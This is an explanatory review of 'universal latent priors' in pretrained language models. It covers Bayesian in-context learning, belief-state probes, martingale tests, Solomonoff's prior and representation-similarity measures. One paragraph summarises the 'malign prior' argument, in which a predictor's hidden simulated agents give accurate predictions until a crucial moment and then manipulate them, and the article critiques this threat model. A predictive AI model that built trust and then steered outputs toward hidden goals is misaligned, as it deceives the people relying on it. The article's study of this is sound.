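# Universal latent priors in pretrained language models and their link to generalisation

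## What is meant by a universal latent prior?

A universal latent prior is, loosely, structure that a large language model may acquire during pretraining and carry into everything it does afterwards. In the full version of the idea, this structure stays the same whatever text the model is processing, separately trained models also develop it, and it influences what the model learns later. The phrase has no settled definition. Writers on language models use the Bayesian terms "latent" and "prior" with varying strictness, and "universal" has at least three meanings in the literature.

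### Language models and pretraining

A language model computes probabilities for text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the single steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The tokens that come before a position are its context, and the text that a user supplies is the prompt.

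Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them. The procedure goes through a vast collection of text and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next. No one lists the facts the model should know, but the text ranges from encyclopedias to emails to scientific papers, and *LMPriors* (2022) points out that predicting the next token across all of it takes a good deal of implicit knowledge about the concepts involved.

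Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is not trained specifically to answer questions. Developers then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. Fine-tuning can change the model's internal structure, so researchers who want to know what structure comes from pretraining alone have reason to study base models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses only base models for this reason.

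Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs that its training data did not contain. When the new inputs also differ in kind from the training data, researchers call this out-of-distribution generalisation. A mild example is when a model that learned to answer customers' questions in English gets one in Welsh.

### Representations, probes and steering

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds a correction to the token's vector, based on that vector and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers that a layer produces are its activations, and the vector of activations for a token or text at a given layer is its representation. *The Platonic Representation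 Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) describes representation as a function f: X → ℝⁿ, from inputs to vectors of n numbers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that engineers use the word for an encoding that the model can use, while philosophers of mind require more before they accept that a state is about something. The engineers' sense is enough for asking whether structure is universal.

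Because every layer mixes in the context, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the vector for "bank" in a sentence about mortgages. So nobody who claims that a model has invariant structure can mean that the vectors themselves never change. The usual candidate for what stays fixed is a direction. The standard illustration comes from word vectors:

emb("king") − emb("queen") ≈ emb("man") − emb("woman")

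Here emb("king") is the vector for "king". Subtracting one vector from another gives the step between them, and the step from "queen" to "king" is nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". That step is a linear direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. Its weak form is that networks represent some features as directions, and its strong form is that they represent all features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such claims are well defined only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset.

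A linear probe finds a direction from labelled examples. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, use a typical method to find a direction for factuality. They assemble yes/no questions, balanced so that each answer is correct equally often, run each question through the model with both answers, and record the activations at the answer token. They then fit a logistic regression on 90% of the questions. It learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true answers and low for false ones, and these weights are the direction. They use the other 10% to test whether the probe works on new questions.

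In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Steering at least tests whether changing the activations along v affects the output.

### Latent variables, priors and posteriors

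A woman gets a message from an unknown number. It could be from her sister, who keeps changing phones, or from a colleague. Before reading it, she puts the chances at 75% for the sister and 25% for the colleague. The message opens with "Dear all". The colleague starts 60% of messages this way, the sister 5%. Multiplying each starting chance by how often that sender opens with "Dear all" gives 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 for the colleague and 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 for the sister. Dividing each result by their sum gives 80% for the colleague and 20% for the sister.

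The sender is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain the observed text. The 75/25 split is the prior, the weight on each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the 20/80 split is the posterior, the weight afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The prior matters a great deal when data are scarce. If the woman had started out 99% sure that the sender was her sister, the same two words would have left her about 89% sure. She can also use the posterior to predict how the message continues, by averaging the two senders' habits in proportion to their posterior weights.

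In text prediction, too, the next token depends on hidden variables, such as topic, author, genre and task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". The next word is "Polish" if the hidden pattern is name and nationality, though "a physicist" would fit if the pattern were name and occupation. The two completed examples favour nationality, and Xie and colleagues treat using them to narrow down the pattern as Bayesian inference over a hidden concept.

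Here, a model's pretraining prior means the set of preferences among hypotheses that it carries from pretraining into a prompt or fine-tuning. Nobody specifies this prior explicitly, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour or representations. Some researchers use the word "prior" much more loosely. *Alignment Pretraining* uses "behavioural priors" to mean tendencies that a model may absorb from how its pretraining text describes AI systems, without referring to a distribution over hypotheses.

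### Three meanings of "universal"

"Universal" can mean "shared by all contexts", so that a single model represents a concept with the same structure in a recipe as in a legal brief. Hu and colleagues call this the dominant view in machine learning, in which concepts are vectors that "persist across contexts", but they question it.

"Universal" can also mean "shared by all models". In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "universal latent representation" in this sense. They conjecture that networks with the same training objective and kind of input, but different data and architectures, converge on a common space, so closely that a program could learn to translate between two networks' vectors without any matched pairs. This is related to, but stronger than, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that neural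 networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) uses the word more narrowly. Its "prior" is how common each word is, and its "universal feature" is that trained models encode this along a single direction.

Solomonoff's prior, an older universal prior from algorithmic information theory, spreads its weight over all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. "Universal" here refers to the range of hypotheses covered and implies nothing about whether two neural networks resemble each other. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes earlier work that approximates this prior by training transformers on the output of random programs.

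Cannella, Teh and colleagues' *Universal priors* (2026) also emphasises breadth of coverage, using the term for training distributions that prepare a statistical estimator for arbitrary test distributions. *Towards Zero-shot Language Modeling* (2021) instead uses "universal prior" for a probability distribution over a network's parameters that favours networks describing human-like languages. It seems safer to set the phrase aside and ask what someone would have to believe to hold the full idea.

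### Three separate claims

Invariance across contexts is the claim that one model represents a concept with the same structure whatever text surrounds it. Convergence across models is the claim that separately trained models develop the same structure. Influence on learning is the claim that structure from pretraining determines how a model generalises from new data.

What counts as "the same structure" depends on how representations are compared. Two models' vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, so they can't be compared number by number, and even models with vectors of the same size could arrange concepts identically except for a rotation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Invariance and convergence also depend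 on this choice. Strict invariance requires a concept's direction to stay fixed, while a weaker version lets every concept move as long as the relations among concepts stay the same. Hu and colleagues build their work on this difference between position and relation.

None of the three claims implies the others, as a toy example shows. Suppose two models represent slang, neutral prose and formal prose. The first places them on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, and the second places them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each model keeps its layout in letters, film dialogue and every other context, so each is invariant across contexts. But the two have not converged, because no rotation or rescaling turns a line into a triangle. If we then fine-tune both models to sort texts by formality, with thousands of labelled examples of all three kinds from every sort of text, the labels determine the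 right answer in every case. Both models learn the same sorting rule, and their layouts from pretraining have no influence on it.

Next, suppose both models place slang, neutral and formal writing at 0, 1 and 2 in letters, but at 0, 2 and 1 in film dialogue. They have converged, because they agree exactly in every context. Neither is invariant, because a probe trained on letters to label position 2 "formal" would mislabel neutral dialogue. With the same thorough fine-tuning, the arrangement again has no influence on learning.

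Influence can occur alone when two models' layouts shift with the context in different ways. For example, in letters, the first model's layout may place neutral prose next to formal prose, while the second's places it next to slang. Both models are then fine-tuned on the same few letters, with the answer "yes" for formal ones, "no" for slang, and no neutral letters. Given a neutral letter, the first model will tend to answer "yes" and the second "no", and this difference comes only from their layouts from pretraining.

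Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, hypothesise that models differing only in their random seed form different representations, and that the one a model happens to form determines how it generalises after fine-tuning. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. If they are right, representations in real networks can strongly influence learning even when models do not converge on the same one.

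| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance across contexts | A probe trained on one kind of text reads the concept correctly in other kinds, and a steering vector has the same effect there | The probe fails or reverses when only the surrounding text changes |
| Convergence across models | Separately trained models agree on which inputs are similar, more than unrelated representations would | Agreement falls to the level of unrelated representations |
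| Influence on learning | Altering the pretrained structure, with the fine-tuning data held fixed, alters how the model generalises | Generalisation stays the same after the alteration |

### Why the question matters

Developers can test a model on only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive once millions of people use it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently. It concludes that standard testing therefore cannot give assurance of safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) likewise includes behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the things that developers of powerful systems do not fully understand. If the three claims hold, researchers can examine something besides a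 model's outputs, and its behaviour on new inputs becomes more predictable.

Each property would bring a separate benefit, though. Invariance would let a probe for deception, trained on staged examples, still measure deception in the middle of a long real conversation. Lampinen and colleagues note that some interpretability methods assume this. Convergence would let researchers reuse a tool on a model's successor without rebuilding it from scratch. Influence on learning would let a developer inspect a base model and predict what it will learn from ambiguous fine-tuning data. Evidence that two models resemble each other is therefore of little help to someone who needs a dependable probe, and Landau and Keren add that resemblance alone does not establish what either model represents. Predictable behaviour could also be bad, because a structure that every model shares could be a flaw.

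## In what sense does a pretrained model have a prior, and where does it come from?

To say that a pretrained model has a prior means that its predictions change with the prompt roughly as a Bayesian's would, so that someone could work back from them to the weights a Bayesian would have given each hypothesis at the start. The model does not contain a list of hypotheses and weights. Researchers have tested this Bayesian description against models' outputs and representations, with mixed results.

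### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Xie and colleagues explain it with a simplified picture of text. Every document has a latent concept θ, and p(θ) is how common that concept is across documents. A model that predicts such documents as well as possible must average over the concepts that could have produced the text so far:

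p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and the sum runs over all concepts θ. The term p(y | x, θ) is the probability of y if θ is the right concept, and p(θ | x) is the posterior weight of θ. Adding examples to the prompt shifts these weights.

Suppose a prompt reads "Franz Kafka: German", "Joseph Conrad: English", "Samuel Beckett: French", and ends with "Vladimir Nabokov:". The words after the names could be nationalities or the languages the writers used. Suppose also that lists of nationalities are nine times as common in the pretraining text, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of nationality. Kafka came from Prague, Conrad from a Polish family and Beckett from Dublin, so each example fits the language reading better. If each is four times as likely under that reading, the three examples multiply the odds for language by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The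 odds become 9 to 64, and the probability of nationality falls to 9/73, or about 12%. If "English" follows Nabokov's name in 5% of nationality lists and 60% of language lists, the probability of "English" rises from 10.5% with no examples to 53% with all three.

If nationality lists had been 99 times as common, the language interpretation would have needed a fourth example to become more probable than the nationality one. So in practice, the pretraining prior determines how many examples it takes to shift a model from its default interpretation.

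Xie and colleagues prove a result of this kind for documents that come from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Here, θ sets the probabilities of the moves. Prompts don't look like these documents, however. A biography may go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but it will hardly ever go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a list of examples does. Each jump is misleading evidence about the concept. The theorem's main condition is that an example must carry more information about the right concept than the jumps can cancel. When this holds, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one as examples accumulate, and the model's top prediction becomes the best possible. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text per jump.

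Small models trained on about 10 million tokens from a mixture of five concepts learned in context, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. Models trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, which include every pair of adjacent tokens but contain no concept to infer. Models trained on the mixture failed on prompts from concepts outside it. A Bayesian learner would fail there too, because evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero.

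*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that none of this proves that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. It is hard to check whether a given task was in the training data when that data is a vast scrape of the internet.

### What a representation has to encode

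If a model predicts like this, something in its representations must do the job of the posterior. Consider a bent coin. To predict the next flip, an observer needs only the number of flips so far and the number of heads, and can forget the order. These two counts are a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary s of the sequence that predicts the next item as well as the whole sequence does:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁, …, xₙ))

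Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) argue in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that a perfect next-token predictor's internal representation has to be a summary of this kind, because the final layers compute the prediction from it alone. They work out what the summary could be in three cases. For independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, it is statistics such as the sample's mean and variance. For a hidden Markov model, it is the posterior over the next hidden state. For data generated by one of a fixed set of hypotheses, it is the posterior over that set.

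To test this, they trained three-layer transformers on each kind of data and fitted linear probes. On sequences from hidden Markov models with four states, the probe recovered the posterior over the next state with 91% accuracy. Accuracy was only 60% when the same representation was used to predict the state chosen by the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through the hidden states. This comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the algorithm uses the whole sequence and the representation covers only the tokens so far. In another test, each sequence was a set of points from one of 784 rectangles. The probe identified the rectangle 87% of the time from 20 points and 99.5% from 50. For rectangles of uneven widths, which are harder to tell apart, the figures were 66% and 88.5%.

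The complete text is also a sufficient summary of itself, so a model could satisfy the theory by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation in a transformer trained on random numbers. The representation at the tenth number encoded that number perfectly, along with the mean and spread of all ten, but encoded each of the other nine only roughly.

### Belief-state geometry

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, make a more specific prediction for hidden Markov models. They call the posterior over the hidden states the belief state. Each new token x turns the belief state η into

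η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

This update applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each possible next state, and 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new weights sum to 1.

Belief states can contain more information than predicting the next token requires. For example, suppose a source repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a new random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit is next, but one who sees 10 can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. Both should give the next bit even odds of being 0 or 1. However, the bit after next is certainly 0 after 01, and has a 75% chance of being 1 after 10. One might expect a model trained only to predict the next token to discard this difference.

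With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional representations to the belief states. They found a plane in activation space that contained the same fractal. When they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

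In Mess3, belief states and next-token probabilities determine each other, so experiments on it can't show which of them the model encodes. To separate the two, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. When they compared distances between the model's representations with distances between belief states, R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) was 0.95. For distances between next-token probabilities, it was 0.31. So the model kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token alone. This result came from several layers combined, and the last layer by itself did not contain the full geometry.

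These were small models trained only on the process in question. Later work has looked for the mechanism and for the same geometry in more realistic settings. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm by which attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens, could perform a constrained form of belief updating. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a model on ordinary-looking text that hides an eight-state variable. A linear map recovers the posterior over that variable from the model's representations, though it is noisier than an optimal observer's. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a large pretrained model for belief states about natural variables, and finds one cluster of features for which both prediction and intervention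 support that interpretation. The paper leaves open whether these geometries arise for variables such as discourse mode or syntactic role.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on pretrained models so far. It tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 20,000-token prompts generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these hidden Markov models were designed for the study, so their outputs are unlikely to have appeared in the pretraining data. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For some of the processes, the probes recovered more than the next-token probabilities could account for.

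They also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief state with the value for a different history. The models' predictions moved towards what that history would justify, and were about as accurate as those of the unmodified models. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

This result seems to conflict with the failure of Xie and colleagues' small models on unseen concepts, perhaps because a large model's pretraining mixture is so broad that it covers even a newly invented process. The result also has weaknesses, most of which Balcells and colleagues discuss. They chose processes that the models could predict well. Probes also scored surprisingly high on sequences with no long-range structure, so part of the score does not reflect knowledge of the particular process. And because next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, the interventions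 may have worked through those probabilities alone.

### Tests of exact Bayesian updating

If the order of some data carries no information, statisticians call the data exchangeable. Patients in a drug trial are an example. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use such data for a test that requires no knowledge of a model's prior. Give the model the results for 50 patients and ask how likely patient 51 is to recover. Then have it make up results for patients 51 to 99, ask about patient 100, and average over many repetitions. Made-up patients contain no information, so a Bayesian's average answer stays the same. This is the martingale property:

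p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model, with GPT-4 as the main exception. With 100 generated flips, many more fell outside it. In the main test on numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on made-up medical records written in words. The models that Xie and colleagues trained have a related flaw, since reordering the same four examples changed their accuracy by 10–40%.

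Under de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that treats data as exchangeable behaves as if it had a latent variable with a prior over it. The idea of a pretraining prior therefore depends heavily on whether the model treats data this way, because a predictor that doesn't has, strictly speaking, no prior.

Some of the failures are less damaging than others, however. Falck and colleagues note that small errors add up over a long run. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22% chance of making one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The failures on long runs of coin flips are therefore weak evidence that a model is not approximately Bayesian. The failures on bell-curve data are harder to excuse, since they came after 100 observations and within 50 generated numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been instruction-tuned, which Falck and colleagues suggest may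 be why they did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3. Results for tuned models are poor evidence about what pretraining alone produces.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, later tested whether the drift lasts by having an instruction-tuned Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They acknowledge that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The probabilities may also settle because the model has started to copy itself. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction on data from a designed prior. These networks violate the property slightly for a few steps and then satisfy it on average. So a network can drift a little early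 on and still approximate a Bayesian well.

Another reply is to accept the failures and measure how much they worsen predictions. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) agree that no current model is exactly Bayesian, because reordering examples changes its predictions. They then calculate how many more bits of prediction error a model incurs than the Bayesian ideal. For scale, predicting a fair coin flip incurs one bit. After 256 observations in sequences made up of two or four distinct symbols, Qwen2.5 models were 0.011 to 0.039 bits worse than the ideal per prediction.

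That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because after 256 observations almost any sensible method will agree with the Bayesian one. Short sequences are more informative, because raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, while a Bayesian method gives it some. Chlon and colleagues find that the models' predictions are closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, and that the margin is largest when there are few examples. We would expect this if the models start with something like a prior.

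Nearly all of these tests use simple data such as coin flips. *Martingale Score* (2025) extends the idea to models that reason in words by testing whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which that belief will change. A Bayesian's initial belief never predicts this, because it should already account for any foreseeable change. The paper calls violations "belief entrenchment".

On the current evidence, "the model has a prior" is an approximation. It works well for short sequences of simple symbols, and less well for long runs and continuous data. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts is mostly unknown, because nobody can write down the correct posterior for them.

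### Data, architecture and simplicity

In Xie and colleagues' model, the prior comes entirely from the data, because p(θ) is how common each concept is in the corpus. A real network's prior could also come from at least two other sources. The architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and training may favour simple solutions among the many that fit the data.

The best evidence for the role of data comes from models that have little else in common. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different points in pretraining. Some are transformers, such as the Pythia family, and others use Mamba or RWKV, architectures that read text by updating a running state. Three simple quantities account for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities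 that the models give to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. All the models also go through the same phases, in which their predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences.

Since the phases hardly depend on the architecture, they probably come from the statistics of text and from the training objective. But they only describe average behaviour on ordinary English. A prior matters most when a prompt is ambiguous, and two models that agree on nearly every word could still resolve such a prompt differently.

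Experiments on synthetic languages show an effect of architecture. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same mixture of hidden Markov models. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM a quarter of its size reached almost the same pretraining loss (1.33 and 1.35), but the LSTM got 96% of the in-context tests right and the transformer 85%. This advantage nearly vanished with a vocabulary of 150. It also might not carry over to real text, because Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well due to their resemblance to hidden Markov models. Still, the result shows that two networks can fit the same data about equally well and differ in what they infer from a prompt. Chlon and colleagues trained networks from scratch with different ways of encoding each token's position, and found that the models' sensitivity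 to the order of examples came from this part of the design. A Bayesian would not have this sensitivity on exchangeable data.

The idea of a preference for simplicity has an exact form in Solomonoff's prior. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The prior probability of a sequence x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

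M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

Choosing a different universal computer changes these probabilities by at most a constant factor, because a translator between the two machines has a fixed length. If a program of ℓ bits generates a sequence, a predictor using this prior has a total loss of at most ℓ bits on that sequence, however long it gets. Nobody can compute the prior exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any more.

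Some AI safety researchers worry that Solomonoff's prior is malign, an argument Paul Christiano set out in 2016 in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Some short programs simulate whole universes, and some of these universes may contain intelligent life. The inhabitants might realise that someone elsewhere is using this prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output correct predictions until a crucial moment, and after that, predictions that serve their own goals. Their predictions could get a large share of the weight if describing their universe takes fewer bits than describing ours and picking out our data within it. The argument concerns an idealised reasoner that weighs every possible program and can run each one for as long as it takes. It does not carry over to a trained network, though there may be other reasons to distrust a network's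 predictions. A network does far too little computation per token to simulate a universe with inhabitants, and its training adjusts a single set of parameters step by step without ever comparing all programs.

### Priors installed by design

The sources of a prior are easier to separate if researchers build the prior themselves. In an early attempt, *Towards Zero-shot Language Modeling*, Edoardo Ponti and colleagues used a varied sample of human languages to estimate a prior over the parameters of a network that predicted text one character at a time. They then applied the prior to languages outside the sample, where it did better than ordinary fine-tuning, whether the model had no text in the new language or a little. But since this prior came from real languages, the experiment can't show how much of it a network could acquire without them.

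Grau-Moya and colleagues used no language data in the work with random programs mentioned earlier. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026), they wanted to know whether transformers can approach Solomonoff's prior in general. *Learning to Learn a Language* also trains a model only on synthetic sequences, but does so to find out whether the model can then predict human language.

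Each of the model's training sequences comes from a new random system of 8 to 32 nodes that update one another by random rules. Some nodes update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or even less often, which creates links between distant parts of the sequence. At each step, the values of eight nodes are rounded to 0 or 1 to make one byte. The model has about 300 million parameters and was trained on 150 billion of these bytes. No system appeared twice, so memorising one would not have helped, and the model had to learn to infer each system from the bytes so far.

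The test used Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and the model's parameters stayed fixed. After a million bytes of context, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with eight for random guessing. Part of the spread comes from the scripts, as an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three. The model also compressed source code, proteins, piano music and speech better than two standard compression programs, gzip and PPMd. On source code, for instance, it needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd.

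A prior learned without any text can therefore help a network learn a lot about a human language from context, if the context is long enough. But even with a million bytes of context, around 200,000 English words, the model predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. Training on text seems to provide a much narrower prior, under which a few words are enough to identify the language and often the topic. The synthetic prior also contains some information about real languages, because its designers chose the training settings according to how well the resulting model transferred to natural text.

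The same model shows how far a trained network can be from Solomonoff's ideal. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so a predictor with Solomonoff's prior would have a total loss of at most that program's length in bits and would then predict practically every digit correctly. After a million digits, the trained model's loss was still one bit per digit, no better than guessing. Its loss fell to 0.04 bits per digit on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, where each term follows from a simple rule about the binary digits of its position. Both sequences have short programs, so the difference is probably in how much computation it takes to find the rule from the digits so far and apply it, which Solomonoff's prior does not depend on.

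## What evidence would show that a prior is universal?

Two language models might both encode how formal a text is without having much else in common. Five kinds of test could show how much more they share. The weakest is to decode a property from a model's representations, and the strongest is to predict how a model will generalise before anyone fine-tunes it.

### Five tests, from weak to strong

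In a decoding test, a linear probe predicts a property such as formality from a model's representations. Success shows that the information is there, but the probe may be detecting longer words or fewer exclamation marks, which also tend to occur in formal texts. Landau and Keren relate this to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". If a mental state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light, correlation alone can't determine whether it means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Decoding is also weak evidence of universality, because probes can succeed in two models that arrange the information differently.

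A similarity test compares how two models represent the same set of inputs. Researchers check whether inputs that are close together in one model's representations are also close together in the other's, more than they would be if the representations were unrelated. The test needs no labels, but a high score doesn't show which features the models share. Both models might group texts by language and length but differ on everything subtler.

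In a translation test, researchers fit a map from one model's vectors to another's on some inputs and try it on others. If it works, the first model's vectors contain enough information to reconstruct the second's, though the reverse may not hold. A powerful enough map could recover the original text from the first model's vector and then compute the second model's vector from that text, so it would succeed even if the models had nothing else in common. A linear map can do little more than rotate, stretch and flatten, so success with one is much better evidence that the models are alike. Researchers still need to test a linear map on new inputs, because with 1,000 inputs and vectors of 4,096 numbers, some linear map will almost always fit all 1,000 perfectly.

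A swap test goes further by replacing the second model's vectors with the translated ones and then running that model's remaining layers. If the output hardly changes, those layers can use what the first model computed. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it, which neither similarity nor translation can establish. However, a translator trained to preserve the second model's output may learn to do the task itself. One way to check is to train the same kind of translator on vectors from an untrained network. If that works equally well, the first model contributed little.

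None of this shows what a model will learn next. To test whether they can predict that, researchers can examine a base model, write down how they expect it to generalise from an ambiguous dataset, such as formal and slang letters with no neutral ones, and only then fine-tune it. A correct prediction would be strong evidence because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. But the representations might not cause the generalisation. Larger models, for example, might have both tidier representations and better generalisation. Researchers could test this by altering the representations while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed. For the finding to be universal, the same prediction method would also have to work on models that weren't used to develop it.

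### Two measures of similarity

The most common similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Suppose there are n inputs. Let X be a matrix whose rows are one model's vectors for them, and Y the same for the other model, with the average of each column subtracted. The matrix K = XXᵀ is then a table of dot products, which measure how similar the first model's vectors are for every pair of inputs. L = YYᵀ is the same table for the second model. In its linear version, CKA measures how closely the two tables match:

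CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), with each sum over all pairs of inputs i and j

The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a model's vectors, or rescaling them all by the same factor, doesn't change the score, but stretching them in one direction usually does. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They prove that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish representations once the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

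A CKA score is hard to interpret by itself. One of the two toy models places slang, neutral prose and formal prose on a line, and the other places them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. After centring, the points on the line are at −1, 0 and 1. The table for the triangle is proportional to one with 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. The formula gives 6 / √(4 × 18), or about 0.71, which looks like strong agreement even though the layouts are very different.

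Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of this geometry. For each input i, let Aₖ(i) be the k inputs whose vectors are closest to it in the first model, and Bₖ(i) the k closest in the second. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, distinguish measures that depend on the size of distances, such as CKA, from measures that depend only on their order, such as neighbour overlap. For example, "Lyon" counts towards the overlap if it is among the ten closest words to "Paris" in both models, however far from "Paris" it is.

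Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they measured alignment with CKA. They then switched to neighbour overlap because they considered CKA's definition of alignment too strict for their purpose. That may be a good reason, but a result is less convincing when researchers choose the measure after seeing a weak result from another one.

CKA alone can be misleading. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's representations of 10,000 pictures and moved all those of one class far away, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered versions quickly dropped towards zero, yet the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Two representations can therefore fail a similarity test and still pass a swap, if the next layer ignores the shift.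 Neighbour overlap would barely change, because pictures that move together keep most of their neighbours.

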